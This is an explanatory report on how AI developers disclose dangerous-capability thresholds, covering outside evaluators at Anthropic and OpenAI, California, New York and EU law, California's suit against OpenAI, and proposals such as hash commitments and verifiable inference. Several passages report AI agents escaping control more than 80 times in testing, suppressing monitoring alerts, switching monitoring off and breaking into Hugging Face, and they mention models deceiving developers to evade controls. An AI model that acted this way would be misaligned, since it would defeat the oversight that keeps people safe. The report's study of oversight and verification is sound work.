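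In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes an arrangement in which evaluators get deep access to information the company won't make public, and publish their own evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. They can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

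Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

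A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The other three are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
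| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | What each agreed assessment needs, such as saved versions of a model, training data or monitoring records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | METR published an assessment three weeks after the announcement | Assessors observe disclosure periods before they publish |
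| Veto | None over METR's conclusions | OpenAI can't have a finding removed from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, but has a say over the use of staff interviews |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, including how redactions affect their conclusions. But if an OpenAI employee told them that a monitoring system had been off for a week, they could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff reveal, and staff may be the only source for things nobody wrote down.

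The other assessments are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

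NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent evaluators.

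Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question, and six weeks is not long to learn how a large company works. The bigger gap is that OpenAI's first assessments cover whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it, but not whether OpenAI was right about a capability threshold. None of the four organisations has the task of checking, for example, its September finding that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. At Anthropic, METR took on a question of that kind almost immediately.

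### METR's assessment of research speed

On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

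This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But the threshold concerns capabilities in general, and models may improve faster on well-specified tasks than on others. The threshold's baseline also predates any significant help from AI, so if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2025, comparing with that period understates the change. METR's finding therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it makes it hard to be confident that Anthropic hasn't.

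Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

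A gap of 0.03 is far too small to matter given how uncertain these estimates are. Under Anthropic's policy, though, whether outside review is required can depend on which side of the line the conclusion falls. The public learned how close the estimate was only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redacted material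 was hard even to describe without revealing it. Much of it was also open to more than one interpretation, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

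In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to withhold the material from the public did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic says it worries that competitors would learn from the report, but they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed secret. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a committee of politicians might need expert help to interpret the evidence. But as long as METR is the only outsider to have seen the evidence, nobody else independent can check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

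## What must developers tell governments, and what reaches the public?

Laws in California and the European Union now require AI developers to disclose some of the information that outside reviewers have had to negotiate for. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to tell an authority more than they tell the public, and none clearly requires them to publish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

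| Law | What the public gets | What only an authority gets | Where trigger status might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report on each model at release | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | In the release report, or for an internal model in the confidential summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | In the release report |
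| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where they help to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and full model reports | In the full report, and perhaps in the summary |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Its main duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define capability thresholds, how they test for them and what safeguards they apply.

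An if-then commitment therefore becomes a legal duty once a developer writes it into this framework. If Larkfield's framework limits access to Heron to thirty employees and Larkfield gives access to fifty, it breaks California law as well as its promise. But Larkfield still writes the rule itself. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose and only required them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Larkfield can also change the rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law appears to let it reword a threshold on 1 June, release Heron on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July.

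When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and of how far it involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't require it to publish scores. The obvious reading is that "results" include the trigger status, but Larkfield might try to comply by writing that it had assessed Heron's hacking abilities and found the remaining risk acceptable. Readers couldn't tell from that whether the committee had recorded "met" and added safeguards, or recorded "not met".

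Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, though an investigator could later ask for the original.

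The release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. For a model that only its own staff use, a large developer sends a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Without Anthropic's own policy, only the disaster agency would have received information about Model 2 under SB 53.

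### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Crossing a threshold doesn't count as an incident. Most of the definition requires that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has come about. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" for the kind of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. No such harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

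The break-in at Hugging Face probably fell short of the injury and damage tests, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on that exception. OpenAI would again be the first to judge whether it applied. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim of such an attack. OpenAI has since called for such a requirement in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, where Lehane (2026) wrote that developers should have to notify organisations promptly in writing when a model gets past their security and reaches protected systems.

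From 2027, the disaster agency will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which company a dramatic incident involved. The report won't include the summaries of internal risk, so readers will learn nothing from it about internal models that haven't caused an incident.

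SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect employees who go to the press. The protection applies to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. Larkfield's testers would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed fifty names in Heron's access logs probably wouldn't. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. If a protected employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

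Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and a tenth of the $10 million that Larkfield stood to gain by ignoring its trigger. A developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so a false "not met" could be illegal. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the attorney general would need to see the test results to tell a lie from an honest mistake.

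### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended text largely follows SB 53. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

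The EU asks for much more, but mostly in private. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its full framework and a report on each such model, normally before the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. If Larkfield signed, officials could look at a few of Heron's break-ins and form their own view of the faulty networks.

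The full report should show whether a model has reached a trigger, because the Code has companies define tiers of risk and compare each model with them. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the company can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These duties mainly cover models that a company puts on the EU market, so a model that only staff in California use may fall outside them.

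Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which it would take far more seriously than California's $1 million. The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine yet.

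### How OpenAI describes its compliance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's full official safety framework for California and the public summary of a longer document for the EU, so the public in both places gets the same text.

When it published the new document in May, OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two documents have similar thresholds, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks in the new one is nearly identical to Critical in the older one. But in the new document's section on safeguards, OpenAI promises not to *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and doesn't repeat the older rule about halting development at Critical.

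SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary promise. California might reply that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also prohibits. No court seems to have ruled on either argument. The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, three months before OpenAI published the separate legal document.

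The new document also covers internal models only narrowly. It addresses the risks that arise when a model evades oversight, for models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally. SB 53 requires a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including this one. OpenAI may address the other risks elsewhere, but readers can't tell from this document how it would assess an internal model that could help an employee build a weapon, for example.

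OpenAI promises to document its assessments in a model report and to publish details in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but it doesn't promise to state the tier. It will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. A company that releases models often could often rely on the last exception, although each new model would need its own report.

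### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2026, when Lehane urged it to adopt mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. OpenAI supports the state laws in the meantime and hopes that Congress will eventually adopt the provisions they share. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still accusing the federal government of leaving regulation to the companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

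*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws. A federal statute could also pre-empt SB 53. SB 53 itself lets the state's disaster agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send their reports to California, so the state could be unaware of incidents that developers had reported to the federal government.

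### What securities filings add

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a public document describing its business and the risks to investors. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". It thought the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover that harm, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

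This disclosure doesn't show whether any particular model has crossed a threshold, but it is useful because the company can be held liable for it. People who buy the shares can sue if the filing contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

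Vague warnings can also become misleading. After discovering a security flaw in its Google+ social network, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that statement. Larkfield's investors could make a similar argument if its filing warned that its models "may one day" be able to break into company networks when the committee had already recorded "met" for Heron. Their argument would be stronger if the finding was about to delay Larkfield's main product.

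But securities law protects people who might lose money on the shares. If Heron were very dangerous to others but Larkfield expected no cost to itself, Heron's status might not be material, and investors might even see it as good news. The law also gives Larkfield a reason to list every conceivable danger, and a reader who finds "our models could cause catastrophic harm" among dozens of other risks can't tell whether anything has happened.

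### California's suit against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Fifteen states also demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued on 16 November.

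The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is a kind of breach that outsiders usually can't see.

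Bonta also alleges that OpenAI kept information from the state. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this figure because Bonta included it in the complaint.

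OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta uses some of those publications against the company, citing OpenAI's own October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is a problem for disclosure, because a company that had published less would have given him less to quote.

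Other plaintiffs have used consumer law to challenge safety claims. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX opens largely with the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Cautious lawyers will notice that plaintiffs can cite both a company's reassurances and its warnings.

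Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers illegal. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far.

### Can a regulator replace the public?

A regulator can read evidence that would be unsafe to publish and punish a company based on it. This looks like the obvious solution when a trigger is secret, and SB 53 was partly meant to work this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to manage their risks but empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

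SB 53 is weak on verification. It gives the disaster agency no express power to test a model or to demand the results behind a summary. The agency must review incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to respond to a worrying summary of internal risk. Bank supervisors had far stronger powers over Silicon Valley Bank and still acted too late.

The agency also can't impose fines. SB 53 lets it pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk, which only people with a specific need to know can access. So it's unclear whether the attorney general, the only official who can sue, would see the summaries without asking. Suppose Larkfield told the agency in March that it couldn't rule out that Heron had met the trigger, and then let fifty employees use it. The agency might know Heron's status and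 the attorney general might hear about the fifty employees, without either realising that Larkfield had broken its rule.

According to Moses, one new California law will let the state approve independent organisations to audit AI developers, under criteria due by May 2027, and another sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited, and until one does, officials will mostly be reading the companies' own accounts.

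Officials also need to know enough to challenge those accounts, and most people with that knowledge have probably worked with the companies or want to. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the disaster agency, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, though they aren't evidence of bias, and the agency needs such people. Companies can also influence the rules more directly. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

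Even a competent and independent regulator may not disclose whether it is investigating a company. When Fortune (2026) asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the attorney general's department would not confirm or deny an investigation. Regulators have good reasons to stay silent, since an announcement can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the department had cleared OpenAI, was still working on the case or had never opened the file. Competitors couldn't learn from this response what the law requires, and voters couldn't judge whether the department was doing its job.

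A fine under SB 53 requires a lawsuit, so California can't use one to punish a company in complete secrecy. The suit against OpenAI arose from a break-in that the company learned about from Hugging Face and announced publicly before the formal investigation began. If a company falsely reported "not met" for an internal model, there would be no victim to raise the alarm. The state would have to learn of it from a whistleblower or question a summary without any obvious reason to doubt it.

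The Governor of California now proposes state-set safety standards, mandatory outside testing from training onwards, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet. The standards would stop developers from writing all their own rules, and the testing would give officials a second source of evidence. A shutdown order would be hard to hide if customers were using the model. But if only Larkfield's staff were using Heron, the state could shut it down and the public might never learn that a trigger existed.

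## Which other partial-disclosure arrangements have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the public something about a secret trigger without publishing all the evidence. Some proposals change who learns what, and when. Others use cryptography or special hardware to let outsiders check a claim without seeing the data behind it. With cryptography, researchers could prove in 2024 what a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed, and by November 2026 they could do so for one with 400 billion. Such a proof can show that a test was run, but not that it was a good test.

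### Publishing only the status

The closest published proposal is in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), which covers what companies that signed the Seoul commitments should disclose before they train a new model. For example, a company could tell the public whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government what security level it has reached and how. Belfield also wants companies to disclose whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold, but leaves open how much of this to make public, because competitors might learn from it.

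A developer could extend this idea to finished models and report on a fixed schedule, although nobody appears to have proposed exactly that. On the first day of each quarter, Larkfield would publish one line per threshold, giving the most serious status among all its models, including those that only its staff use. A report might read "cyberattacks: met; biological weapons: cannot be ruled out; automated research: not met". Larkfield would keep the scores, the methods and even Heron's name secret.

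The timetable matters because Larkfield would have to report even when it had nothing alarming to disclose, so a missing report would be a warning. Fixed dates would also make it harder for rivals and thieves to link a change of status to a particular training run. However, they would delay disclosure. If Heron met a trigger on 2 January, the public would not hear until 1 April.

The main weakness is that outsiders can't tell a false "not met" from a true one. Belfield suggests a partial check in which companies would disclose the expected length of a training run, the computing power, the training data and the capabilities they expect. These should roughly fit together, because more computing power and data usually produce a more capable model. If Larkfield planned to use ten times as much computing power as last time but expected no improvement in hacking, outsiders would have reason to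 ask why. A forecast is also useful because Larkfield has to make it before anyone knows the model's score. But the check is crude, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in a particular skill.

### Telling different people different things

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before training. Four are the dates, computing power, data and expected capabilities. The other four are how the company will monitor the model during training, where the computers are and who owns them, how the company protects the computers, and who will test the model and for how long. For most of these, Belfield would weigh the commercial harm of publication against the public benefit.

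Companies have little reason to hide the testers' names, since they usually publish them afterwards. Knowing a data centre's location could help attackers, but the largest sites are increasingly hard to hide because satellite images can show their gas turbines and power connections. Belfield doesn't expect disclosure to be a burden, as companies should already have this information. Sharing it with governments or the public should not break competition law, though sharing it privately with a few rivals might.

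*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share some safety information with their rivals. Only governments would learn how a developer built and trained a model. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. Larkfield's competitors would therefore see the evidence that Heron can break into networks, but not what data Larkfield trained it on. Developers would receive other developers' information only if they contributed their own.

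The boundary between these categories isn't always clear. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced method for controlling a model is a safeguard but can also reveal how to build a better model. They also leave open whether developers' reports should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a threshold.

Their proposal includes some ways to enforce honest reporting. Each developer could pay a bond when it joined and get the money back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. A law could protect developers from being sued over what they report, and punish false reports. But Kolt and colleagues warn that if developers have to disclose test results, some may test less rigorously. The proposal also has no tier for the general public, so audience costs would depend on officials, experts and rivals being willing to speak up.

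*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes an earlier start, with developers reporting "precursory" capabilities, the components of a dangerous ability, as soon as they identify them. For example, Heron might learn to find security flaws months before it could exploit them unaided, and officials could use those months to prepare.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes sort the information they receive into what they share with other countries' institutes by default, what they consider sharing case by case, and what they share only with highly trusted partners. Careless sharing could leak capabilities or damage the institutes' relationships with companies.

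Developers have so far promised little of this. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which the developer says it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Larkfield had made this promise and believed its safeguards had reduced the risk from Heron, it could tell no one and still claim to have kept it. Stelling and colleagues gave the developer half marks for information sharing because the language was vague.

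### Warning defenders first

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the company that can fix it before they tell the public. O'Brien and colleagues adapted this practice to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), after interviewing 66 experts. Under their proposal, a "finder" (the developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher) who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability reports it to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and sends them to "defenders", such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

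O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure partway through training:

1. The developer notices the improvement in a test and reports it to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which checks the result and alerts the National Security Council.
3. The developer tightens its security and limits how people can use the model.
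4. Government agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure, and the owners fix them.
5. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

Anthropic's early briefings and limited release of Mythos Preview were similar in some ways. But the company chose which organisations got access, and it told the public about the model at the start.

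Developers have several reasons not to report. They may fear that the government will leak their secrets, or that the news will damage their reputation. Even running the test could be illegal, since a tester might commit a crime by prompting a capable model to work out classified nuclear information. If "dangerous" is vaguely defined, cautious companies may send the coordinator many trivial reports while others leave out serious ones.

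The procedure is designed to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. That is a sensible way to reduce harm, but it does little to enforce a promise. If Larkfield told the coordinator about Heron and then ignored its own thirty-person limit, the defenders might be too busy fixing software to check, and nobody else would know to check.

### Publishing later, or without names

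Deadlines would make coordinated disclosure more useful to the public. Larkfield could tell the coordinator within a week of a determination, publish the status after three months, and publish the scores and most of the method after a year. The coordinator, but not Larkfield, could extend a deadline if defenders needed more time. This arrangement combines O'Brien and colleagues' procedure with the delayed publication that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for sensitive biological findings.

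Larkfield's committee would then decide knowing that outsiders would eventually read the evidence. The delay should be counted from the determination, because if it were counted from release, Larkfield could keep an internal model secret indefinitely. But a year is long enough that, by the time anyone discovered a bad decision, Larkfield might have replaced Heron twice and the committee's members might have left.

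An agency could also publish totals without naming any company, as US regulators do with problem banks. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a developer's name from damaging reports before other developers and experts see them, while giving officials the full version. They warn that readers may still be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran.

Totals can also reveal individual results, because there are few leading developers. If five report to an agency, a total showing that none or all of them are over the cyberattack threshold reveals every company's status. If the total is one, the developer that crossed the threshold learns that it is ahead of its rivals, which is commercially valuable. If Larkfield has already announced that Heron meets the trigger, a total of one also shows that no other developer has crossed the threshold.

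Pooled totals can still expose false reporting. If the agency announced a total of zero, Larkfield's testers would know that either their employer or the agency had given a false figure. An accurate total would also show legislators that a particular danger had arrived. But the public wouldn't know which company had broken its promise, so it couldn't punish that company.

### Sealing a result for later

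Delayed publication gives a developer time to alter its records before releasing them. A hash commitment is a simple way to make such changes detectable. The developer immediately publishes a hash of each record, a short code computed from its contents, and reveals the record later. Changing even a comma in the record would produce a different code. Anthropic has published hashes of this kind for software flaws it had not yet described.

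Before testing Heron, Larkfield would write down its plan, including the 40 networks, the warning level of 20 and how to treat networks with setup errors, and publish only a hash of the plan. After the test, it would publish a hash of the results. When Larkfield later released the two documents, or showed them to an auditor, anyone holding them could recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing had changed. Larkfield's committee could then no longer invent a rule for the five faulty networks after seeing that Heron had broken into them.

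The sealed file must contain a long random number. Without one, a rival could compute the hashes of "met", "not met" and "cannot be ruled out" and see which matched the published one. A score out of 40 would take at most 41 guesses.

Hashes can also show that a test hasn't changed. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out that a company could publish the hash of a private set of questions and use the same set for every new model. Outsiders could then follow the scores over time, knowing that the company hadn't switched to easier questions.

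Developers don't seem to seal their threshold determinations in this way, although doing so would require almost no resources. Larkfield could still cheat by sealing ten plans with ten different warning levels and later opening the most convenient one, or by refusing to open any. A public register that allowed one numbered entry per model and test, with a date for opening it, would fix both problems, but it would not stop Larkfield from sealing a false result.

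### Running the test in secure hardware

To show that a result is genuine, someone has to tie it to a real test of a real model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attestable Audits* with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The hardware holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement of exactly which software is running inside.

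If Larkfield and an outside auditor used the system to test Heron, it would work like this:

1. The environment starts up, creates an encryption key and publishes a signed statement of its software.
2. Larkfield and the auditor check the statement. Larkfield then sends in Heron, and the auditor sends in the test program and questions, all encrypted.
3. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
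4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and this goes into a public log.
5. A customer who later uses Heron inside such an environment can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

This arrangement removes two of the better reasons for secrecy. The auditor can reuse the questions because Larkfield never sees them, and Larkfield doesn't have to trust the auditor with its most valuable asset because the auditor never sees the model.

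Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on Amazon's secure hardware. They ran it on ordinary processors and had to compress it to fit into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the secure environment and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The researchers expected that secure graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

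Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. A similar drop would be a serious problem in a test for dangerous abilities, because a compressed Heron might score below the warning level even if the full version would not.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make a leak more likely, since a thief would need to break only one of the systems. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this approach depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which run some of the leading models.

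### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the secret is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The statement is roughly "I have a model whose weights have this hash, and when I ran it on these questions, it gave these answers".

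South and colleagues first translate the model into a list of arithmetic steps. The developer runs the test as usual, then computes a proof that each answer follows from its question and the hidden weights. It can publish all the answers with their proofs, so readers can work out the score themselves, or it can hide the answers too and add another proof that they add up to the stated score. Because the hash of the weights is public, customers can later ask for proof that the model serving them is the one that was tested.

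Computing a single proof for a tiny language model, with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Language models need a proof for every token, so a 1,000-token answer would have taken about 32 days on one machine. Checking a proof, however, took less than three seconds.

Later systems were much faster. zkLLM, which came out a few months afterwards, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). But *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models.

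That judgement was out of date about nine months later. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one high-end graphics chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor.

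| System | Model size | Cost of proving | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Far too slow for useful models |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Approximates some of the model's calculations |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | About 0.009 seconds per token | Proves an integer version of the model |

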